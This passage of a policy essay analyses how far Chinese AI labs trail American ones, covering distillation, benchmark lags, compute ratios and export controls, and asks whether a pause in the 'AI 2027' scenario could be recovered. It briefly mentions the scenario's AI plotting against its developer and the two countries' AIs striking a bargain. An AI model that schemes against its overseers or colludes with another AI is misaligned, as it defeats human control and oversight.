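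A pause gives the lab time to improve its security against theft, which is one of Parrack's arguments for slowing down. But it also gives thieves longer to steal a model that hasn't been replaced by a better one. If they succeed a month into the pause, the pause is over, even if the table lists a longer one for that lead.

Research methods are easier to steal than weights. Many of OpenBrain's methods are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and its employees go to parties and share houses with people from rival companies. An article in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, says that AI knowledge in general leaks easily and is quickly copied. A follower can also learn some things without spying, and the leader can't take that knowledge back by pausing. The essayist Gwern, quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, points out that once one country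 has built AGI, others will know that it can be done and, increasingly, how.

Distillation requires only access to a model, not theft or inside information. The developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions and trains a weaker "student" on the answers. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and produced 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train a version of Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they can pay for an expensive answer once and then reuse it. Reuters also reported, in an investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), that distillation can't reproduce everything the teacher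 can do and that the student's developer still needs a lot of computing power.

Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. OpenBrain never releases Agent-4, so DeepCent cannot distill it. If a real lab paused but then released the models it had held back, it would help its followers reach the level at which it stopped.

Once the follower catches up, it has nobody ahead to copy, and how much it slows depends on how much of its speed came from copying. Suppose a Chinese lab is six months behind the leader and moving just as fast, but half of its progress comes from copying. If the leader stops, the lab catches up after six months, as in the table, and then moves at half its former speed. After a nine-month pause, it would be ahead by a month and a half's worth of progress instead of three.

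In practice, catching up would probably slow down earlier. A teacher that is barely better than its student has little left to teach, so the last part of the gap should take longer to close than the first.

### How much Chinese progress depends on distillation

The strongest official claim comes from an advisory that the NSA, the FBI and America's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published on September 8, 2026. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese AI companies' development strategy. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and counted millions of exchanges with American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how the companies disguised their requests, starting in late 2024.

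Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar accusations in February. Anthropic announced that three Chinese labs had used fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to a memo from Fudan University (2026). OpenAI made its allegations in a letter to American lawmakers, PBS reported in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

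These numbers show that Chinese companies distill on a large scale, but not how good their models would be without distillation. A few thousand well-chosen answers can teach a model a useful skill, while millions of routine ones may teach it little.

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with how Chinese developers work called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since American officials want tighter controls and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

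Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. Government documents encourage it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though they don't tell companies to distill American models in particular. Many of the uses Reuters described were narrow. In one paper from February 2026, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o, then nearly two years old, to teach a small model to divide programming work among AI agents. That looks more like a way to build cheap specialized tools than to match the best American models.

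Chinese officials reject the accusations. At talks in Chengdu in July, they told American officials that distillation is a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to the US official who described the talks. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry called its claims unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

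The officials are right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that it is a recognized and useful method in AI research. Ideas also travel from China to America. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers who build products on Chinese models. Neither point shows how much the Chinese companies gain from distilling American models.

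Other estimates combine the effect of copying American advances with that of evading chip controls. In Alexander's account of China's strategy, smuggled chips and stolen American advances would keep the gap to one or two years instead of four or five. Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* suggests that America and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped both distillation and evasion of chip export controls. Both estimates imply that China would be much further behind on its own. Anthropic sells the models that Chinese companies are distilling, so it would benefit from the measures it recommends.

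### Whether an American slowdown would slow China too

If Chinese labs depend heavily on American ones, America could slow both countries by slowing down alone. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for limiting American AI development. Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill, and worse algorithms and models to steal.

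The blog post *America First* points to a tension in the opposing case. People who warn that China would overtake a slower America sometimes also say that China keeps up by copying America. Both claims can be true if China catches up by copying and then pulls ahead through its own research, but pulling ahead should then be slower than catching up. The post's author admits that the argument is speculative and rests mostly on "a few interesting tweets". One of them is independent researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what contributed to the abilities of Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI. The author would like someone to measure how much of each new foreign model derives from American ones.

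Some people in both countries expect followers to struggle without a leader. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other labs' breakthroughs. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of SapienX, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that distillation transfers selected abilities into a cheaper system and does not make its users independent of the best models. But *America First* credits Chinese labs with several techniques that American labs have since adopted, so the Chinese labs would keep making some progress on their own.

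The effect would be small in a short pause. A Chinese lab six months behind has six months of better American work to learn from, and it would still have nearly all of it during the first month of an American pause. American companies could make the effect start sooner by making their models harder to distill. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as companies get better at detecting distillation.

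Unless it had stolen the leader's weights or methods, a Chinese lab that stayed within two weeks of the best American internal models would probably be doing most of the work itself, and it could keep going after the Americans paused. A lab that depended mainly on distillation would find it hard to get that close, because it has to wait until a model is available, collect its answers and train on them, while the leader keeps improving. If it did get that close, it would run out of things to copy within weeks, so a pause would affect it almost immediately.

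## How far behind Chinese labs are in late 2026

As of December 2026, the best Chinese models that outsiders can use are probably six to nine months behind the best American ones. In the summer, just after two strong Chinese releases, most careful estimates were four to six months. Some other published figures are much smaller, including "a couple of weeks" and "3%", mainly because they measure something other than the lead as defined here.

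### Dating a Chinese model by its American equal

The most direct way to measure the lag is to find the American model that a new Chinese model equals and count the months between their releases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, does this with a method borrowed from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and works out from the results how able each model is and how hard each task is:

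chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Here a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance.

CAISI (2026) applied this to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a model's odds of solving a task increase tenfold with every 400 points. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI put the lag at eight months because the American model closest to V4 Pro, GPT-5, was then about that old.

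DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, because they put V4 Pro level with models OpenAI and Anthropic released around February. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of them are private, so developers can't easily train for them.

The lag had shrunk by June 16, when the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which puts the lag at six months. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, which puts the lag at four months.

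Epoch AI used a similar statistical method and got a lower figure, finding that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The leading open-weight models were Chinese, so this is a fair guide to China's lag, though it leaves out any better model that a Chinese company kept closed. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

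Another Beijing company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3 on July 16. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) used two indexes to estimate how far K3 trailed American models. It was about a month and a half behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On Epoch AI's index, it scored between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Comparing the two countries' long-run trends instead of individual models gave a gap of 6.1 months.

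scaling01 trusts Epoch AI's index more. Artificial Analysis sets the weight of each test by hand and gives 58% of the total to agent work and short coding problems, while Epoch AI's method takes account of how hard each benchmark is. K3's score on that index was preliminary, however, since it rested on the few benchmarks available within days of the announcement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, reached a similar result by judgment: at least four months behind, and most likely about six.

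scaling01 also looked ahead, which matters more for the length of a pause, and estimated when China would match Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April. On its own trend, Moonshot would match it in late December 2026. On the slower trend for China as a whole, that would happen in March 2027. If American labs had stopped at Mythos Preview's level when K3 came out, China would have caught up in about five to eight months, provided that its labs kept up their pace without newer American models to learn from.

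### How a 3% gap can be a six-month lag

The percentages come from comparing scores on a single date. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the two countries' models at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had lowered its figure to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Neither article explains how the analysts calculated the percentages.

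Suppose the best American model scores 97 on a test in April and its successor scores 100 in October. If a Chinese model scores 97 that October, it is 3% behind in score and six months behind in time. If the American score had risen from 97 to 100 in two weeks, the same 3% gap would have been a lag of two weeks.

Kimi K3 had a preliminary score of 155.5 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 160 for Anthropic's Fable 5, which was released five weeks earlier. K3's score was less than 3% lower, but K3 was roughly five months behind on the same index. That 4.5-point gap is large because the best score rises by only about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The percentage means little because the index has no natural zero. Adding 100 points to every model's score would cut K3's gap to 1.7% without making K3 any better.

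The choice of test matters at least as much. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions and the far more capable Mythos Preview scored 93%, which left neither much room to improve. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%.

Even on the same index, the measured gap can halve within a few months. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored the best Chinese models at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60, a gap of 10%. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57 and Fable 5 at 60, a gap of 5%. In late October, the company revised its index, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks, harder reasoning and more private tests.

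In early December, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026) reported the new test scores in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led with 65, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked 12th with 47, a gap of 28%. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old tests. Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure long independent work instead of the ability to answer questions. Newer American models may also explain part of Kimi's drop in rank. The increase in the gap from 3% in October to 28% in December therefore doesn't mean that Chinese AI suddenly collapsed.

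### What moved the estimates this year

In the first half of 2026, American officials and AI leaders took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That confidence weakened in June, when the Chinese model GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, where a model programs on its own. Another Chinese model, K3, then beat every American model in a test of building web pages.

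Some observers concluded that the race was level. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", and the headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. The release dates make the gap look smaller than it was. K3 came out a week after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but scored below both Sol and Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index. In September, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University still called the gap "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*.

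During the autumn, American restrictions began to slow the Chinese labs. OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distill. On November 19, a new US rule took effect that requires licenses for Chinese companies to use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centers. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on the safeguards against distillation and said the licensing rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models but expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

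The delay at Z.ai is useful evidence of how much of China's ability is homegrown and how much comes from American models and chips, a question that *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) raises. If better safeguards can delay a flagship model, at least one leading Chinese lab still depends on American models to some extent. The evidence is thin, though, since it comes from one anonymous source and concerns one model.

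Delays matter because China's lag grows every day until it releases a better model. K3 was about five months behind in July. The American models that most closely match it date from February and March, so the lag would now be nine to ten months if China had released nothing better since. K3.1 Pro has probably made up some of that.

Dan Wang of Stanford's Hoover Institution put the current lag at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* on November 12. That would fit this arithmetic, but Wang did not explain how he arrived at the figure. Two weeks later, the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecast a future lag of up to nine months.

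| Chinese models | Date | Lag | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months | CAISI, government tests |
| Best open-weight models | From January 2026 | Four months on average | Epoch AI, index of many benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About six months; four in hacking | CAISI, government tests |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | About a month and a half | scaling01, from Artificial Analysis' index |
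| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01, from Epoch AI's index |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | At least four months, probably six | Mowshowitz, judgment |
| Chinese labs in general | November 2026 | Six to nine months | Freedom Frequency, no method given |

The longer-run average of seven months that Epoch AI calculated is also close to these figures, but it mostly reflects models from before 2026.

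### Why the real lag could be longer

Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. The public didn't get a comparable model, Fable 5, until June 9. scaling01 suspects that American labs held back their strongest models in the summer because of legal uncertainty over the models' hacking and weapons-related abilities, and that K3 had caught up with a generation those labs had already moved past. Longer safety tests at American labs might add another month to the true gap.

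Developers can also make a model look better by choosing or training for particular tests. Moonshot's K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking, long documents or advanced mathematics. On Epoch AI's difficult mathematics test, K3 did worse than a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI's private software test found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

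Hacking shows how wide a gap the overall scores can hide. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the power to run any code they liked in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. (It did complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.)

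But training for public tests cannot explain all of K3's success. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), the model came second to Fable 5 on realistic office work drawn from files that nobody outside the company had seen. It took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. Needing so much computing matters in an AI research race because a country with few chips can run fewer copies of the model.

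### Why it could be shorter

An average over many skills can also make China look weaker than it is at the important ones. K3 was as good as Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Better kernels let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, so this skill matters more than most in an AI research race.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, each ahead in different areas. For example, ByteDance makes one of the world's strongest video generators, and the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. If the government merged these companies' research, as it does in the scenario, the combined project could be better than any of them is now. One lab's delay also need not hold back the country, since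 another may release a stronger model in the meantime.

Chinese models are also popular. In the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many companies' models, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third. The ranking partly reflects price. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than the American model closest to it in ability and price. Wide use can give China commercial and even military advantages that capability tests don't measure, but it doesn't bring Chinese labs closer to building more powerful AI.

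Some Chinese experts put the lag well below the American estimates. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that it had narrowed to two or three months, roughly one generation of models, but he gave no measurements. In the same article, Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, called Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. As an American government body, CAISI has its own interests in the comparison, but it publishes its methods and scores, and independent estimates from Epoch AI's index are only a little lower than CAISI's.

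### How the scenario's lead compares

AI 2027, published in April 2025, accurately forecast how far Chinese labs would trail in mid-2026. It put DeepCent six months behind OpenBrain. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 in June 2026 was also six months, and most estimates for K3 a month later were about five or six months.

The match is less exact for internal models, which are what the scenario compares. If American labs typically keep their models in-house for three and a half months before public release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and Chinese labs keep theirs for one month, a public lag of six months means an internal lag of eight and a half. If the American delay is only six weeks, the internal lag is about six and a half months. The scenario may therefore have understated America's lead, but probably by no more than a few months.

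The two-month American lead in August 2027 looks less likely. For that, Chinese labs would have to make up four to seven months in about eight months, just as they lose access to chips and American models. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 found no sign that they were on course to catch up. On Artificial Analysis' old index, however, Chinese models were on course to overtake American ones in late 2027. Qi expects that America, already ahead in capability, will also progress faster because of AI that helps with research, though he concedes that there is not yet enough evidence of this.

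A real theft like that of Agent-2 in AI 2027 could still shrink the lead that far. If there is no such theft and China doesn't pool its labs' chips, an American lab facing the same choice in August 2027 would more likely lead by six months or more. The main reason to doubt this is K3, which was within about six weeks of the best American models on one widely used index and matched them in at least one skill that speeds up AI research.

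## Whether more computing power could restore a lost lead

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain recovers because it has five times DeepCent's compute once AIs do all the research. This could work, but it would be slow. On a reasonable estimate, five times the compute turns a tie into a two-month lead in three to four months, if China can't copy the results. America as a whole has at least a fivefold advantage today, but several companies share it, and it could shrink a great deal by 2030.

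### Why chips might outweigh talent

Better researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips as long as people do the research. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project argues that compute matters more than talent even then. China has four times America's population and graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering, but America recruits from the whole world, so the authors aren't sure which country has more talent. For the sake of argument, they assume China has two to four times as much. In their model of AIs joining the research, the pool of researchers becomes 1,000 times as large and each AI is as productive as the best human researchers, but research speeds up only 25x because the number of chips for experiments stays the same. The authors conclude that an advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" on this scale. They add that OpenAI spends six times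 as much on compute as on labor.

Their own numbers don't support that conclusion. A thousandfold increase in talent is about ten doublings, so if it makes research 25 times as fast, each doubling speeds research up by about 1.4x on average. Four times the talent would then give a speedup of about 1.9x. Parrack estimates that a real lab would need 3.5 times the compute to get the same speedup. The first doublings would probably help more than the later ones, since chips get scarcer as more researchers share them.

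But human talent should matter little once AIs do the research. China's researchers could help it catch up before that point, but they could do much less to stop OpenBrain from pulling away afterward, which is when OpenBrain regains its lead in the slowdown ending.

### What compute has bought so far

*Why America Wins* says America's lead is short mainly because its chips are divided among many companies. The authors expected the country's fivefold advantage in compute to hold through 2027. They estimated that export controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. Those companies reportedly spent a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did, which at the higher price bought roughly a sixth as much compute.

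Leaks also keep the lead short. For example, companies often hire away researchers who know how a rival's models work. The authors think leaks are why all the big companies in both countries are within about a year of each other.

A large compute advantage has not recently widened the American lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was only about six months behind the best American models in June 2026. If research speed grew with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate suggests, Anthropic's research should have been about three times as fast as Zhipu's, and Zhipu should have fallen another eight months behind every year. Instead, the Chinese lag got shorter between early 2025 and the summer of 2026.

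Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* uses the same trend to argue that withholding compute from China does not preserve a lead. By its account, the gap shrank from 12–14 months to two or three. Most measurements support a larger current gap, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), Lennart Heim, who then led research on compute at RAND, an American think tank, offered one explanation by comparing chips to production lines. A company with few lines can still build one excellent product, but it can't build many copies or try out many designs. American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their best models, so a Chinese lab with fewer chips can still train a competitive one. On this view, a chip shortage limits the amount of AI a country can use more than it limits the quality of its best model.

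The other explanation is that Chinese labs have kept pace by copying, which would no longer help them once they caught up. In that case, OpenBrain's recovery would be easier than the record suggests. It would be harder if Chinese labs keep pace because compute matters less than Parrack thinks. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes.

### OpenBrain's recovery in numbers

Suppose OpenBrain's research is r times as fast as DeepCent's whenever the two have equally capable AI. If OpenBrain is B months behind, it needs B / (r − 1) months to catch up. From then on, its lead grows by 1 − 1/r months every month. The table applies these formulas and the square-root rule to three cases.

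| OpenBrain's share of world compute against DeepCent's | Compute ratio | OpenBrain's speed relative to DeepCent's | Time to make up a one-month lag | Lead gained each month once level | Time from level to a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% against 10%, with consolidation | 5 to 1 | 2.2x | Three and a half weeks | 17 days | 3.6 months |
| 20% against 10%, without it | 2 to 1 | 1.4x | Ten and a half weeks | Nine days | 6.8 months |
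| Equal shares | 1 to 1 | 1x | Never | None | Never |

The top row fits the story fairly well. If the companies are level in December, OpenBrain should be about a month ahead in February, when *AI 2027* describes its lead as small. By July, when the two AIs strike their bargain, it should be nearly four months ahead. Without the other companies' chips, it would be only two months ahead in July, so America's AI could presumably demand less. With equal compute, OpenBrain could regain the lead only by finding better methods or slowing DeepCent down.

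The result depends heavily on the square-root rule, which is uncertain. If research speed were proportional to compute, OpenBrain would need two and a half months to build a two-month lead. Taken at face value, the scenario's multipliers for February make OpenBrain only a third faster, so it would need eight months. But each multiplier compares a company only with itself, so it may leave out part of what OpenBrain gains from more chips.

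### The American advantage in late 2026

Most recent estimates give America seven to ten times as much compute as China. Epoch AI made the newest detailed count, relying mainly on customs records and on the fact that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("America alone holds over 70% of the world's AI computing power") that Epoch AI found the United States has acquired 72% of new AI compute since 2022 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker.

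| Source | Date of estimate | American compute relative to China's |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | 5x |
| RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) | May 2025 | About 6x (77% against 12%) |
| Astral Codex Ten | November 2025 | 10x |
| Epoch AI, reported by 何 | October 2026 | About 7x |
| Parrack | October 2026 | 9x |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | About 7x |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Customs records can miss smuggled chips, for example, and a Chinese company may rent American chips in a third country. The table therefore doesn't prove that the advantage has grown since 2024, although several of the sources suggest it has.

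America's lead in compute, measured in time, is several times as long as its lead in models. Luke Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3x a year since 2022. If China's compute grew at that rate, China would need a little over a year and a half to increase it sevenfold and almost two years to increase it ninefold. Growth may now be slower. Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the compute of newly sold chips has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. At that rate, China would need two to two and a half years.

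### Forethought's case for relying on compute

Parrack bases his case for pacing on this difference. He uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below its maximum speed, for instance by limiting how much compute labs may use for it, while still using existing AI. His analysis for Forethought concludes that America has room to do this because its real advantage is a compute lead of several years, not a research lead of a few months.

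If one American lab has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, it could match the Chinese lab's research effort with less than 30% of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. It could also put twice as much compute into research as the Chinese lab, slowly increase its lead, and still have over 40% of its chips left. Parrack adds that a lab might not lose any time by slowing down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of these problems.

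He also argues that America would keep an important advantage if the two countries' AIs became equally capable, because it could run about nine times as many. That would be enough to put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker and still outnumber China's AI workers everywhere else. If China spent half its compute on research and one American project matched it, America would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. If three American labs each matched China's effort, the figure would be 15. Heim made a similar argument in 2025, when he estimated America's advantage at about ten to one.

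The argument is strong for economic output and cyberdefense, where many copies can work at once. It is weaker in the situation OpenBrain faces in October 2027, when its best AI is plotting against it, because nine times as many misaligned AIs would make America less safe.

Parrack raises three objections to his own argument. China might pool its compute while America cannot, export controls might fail during an American slowdown, and America might lose its lead by accident.

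His figures are somewhat reassuring about an accident. A lab whose research is 1.9 times as fast could make up a one-month lag in about five weeks, and America would have far more AI at work even during those weeks. But America might notice too late. If the Chinese lab kept its best model secret until it was six months ahead, the American lab would need almost seven months to catch up, and by then the Chinese AI might already have given China a decisive military advantage.

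A pooled Chinese effort is a more serious problem. In *Why America Wins*, the leading American company has only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of a national Chinese project. Its research would be only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the project's, so it would need 2.5 to 4.5 months to make up a one-month lag. China's chips now belong to many companies, which is one reason Parrack's 3.5-to-1 edge is larger than the 2-to-1 edge OpenBrain has before taking over its rivals' chips.

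### If American companies do not merge

America's best response to a pooled Chinese effort is to pool its own chips. In the slowdown ending, this takes only weeks because the rival companies' leaders agree to it. Real leaders would have good reasons to refuse. Their companies are worth far more than the token payments in the story, and the government would be asking them to abandon their most advanced projects because a competitor's AI had turned out to be dangerous.

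Politics would make it harder still. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, describes how the Democrats won Congress in November amid a growing backlash against data centers. Democratic leaders presented the result as a rebuke to an overly powerful technology lobby. A Republican president who then gave one company half of the world's AI compute could expect hearings and lawsuits.

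A delay would slow OpenBrain's recovery but not prevent it. For each month that a court held up the merger, OpenBrain would gain nine days on DeepCent instead of 17. If it were a month behind when the case began, it would need two and a half months to catch up instead of less than one. The government could also try a partial merger. If this gave OpenBrain, say, 35% of the world's compute, it would be almost 1.9 times as fast as DeepCent. It would get more than half of the full merger's extra speed from half of the extra chips.

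America might not need the merger if China failed to pool its own chips. But the Chinese government can direct its companies more easily than the American government can, and an American attempt to merge would give China a reason to pool its chips.

### Smuggled, rented and licensed chips

China can also narrow the gap by getting more American chips. Export controls have failed on a large scale before. Heim reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for China's Huawei through a proxy company. Together, the dies gave China about as much computing power as a million H100s. At the time, Heim thought smugglers had brought in only tens of thousands of chips.

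The true number now looks much higher. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, reported that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. If each chip uses one to two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million chips.

A single leak of this size matters less each year because the world's stock of AI chips is growing fast. The chips TSMC made for Huawei would be about 1% of the total that the AI Futures Project expected by the end of 2027. China would need a growing supply of American chips to keep its share.

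Until recently, Chinese companies could get such a supply legally by renting American chips in other countries. The export rule of November 19 now restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license when an exporter knows that a data center will give Chinese companies compute above a threshold of roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license.

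The rule also requires licenses to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. On November 23, the Commerce Department then blacklisted seven Southeast Asian entities, including Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers with American compute.

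How much this helps depends on enforcement. Rhodium Group measured America's advantage as the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies. It estimated that strict enforcement against smuggling and foreign rentals, together with an end to licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, would raise that advantage in 2027 from 6x to 12x. If that is right, these channels would otherwise supply about half of China's compute. Rhodium Group also modeled a deal in which Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies, and found that America's advantage would peak at 7x in 2027 and then decline. The firm thinks the most likely outcome is between these two scenarios, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree.

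Even if the controls failed completely, China would not catch up immediately, because its companies invest much less. Brookings notes that Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. The Chinese government could provide more money, but chips and data centers would still take time to build.

### Chinese chipmaking and the 2030s

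In the longer run, China could make its own chips, but they are still far from matching America's. The AI Futures Project noted in 2025 that Huawei needed about twice as much silicon as Nvidia to get the same performance from a large server, even with Taiwanese wafers and South Korean memory. Heim estimated that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips would take 300,000 of Huawei's best. The main obstacle is getting the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, has built them, and America and its allies don't allow China to buy them.

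*Why America Wins* forecasts that China will make significant numbers of competitive chips in the early 2030s, or in the late 2030s if America strictly controls the equipment and components. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency, thinks Chinese chips are at least a decade from coming close to the best American ones. Rhodium Group's estimates of America's advantage in 2030 vary widely. Under strict enforcement, the advantage is 17x if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly and 5x if it grows quickly. Under the deal on rented chips, it is 5x with slow growth and 3x with quick growth.

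If America had only three times as much compute as China, the advantage would be too small for one company to rely on. If the leading American company still had a fifth to a quarter of America's chips and China pooled two-thirds of its own, the two projects would have about the same amount of compute. An American company that fell behind could then catch up only if the government merged it with its rivals.

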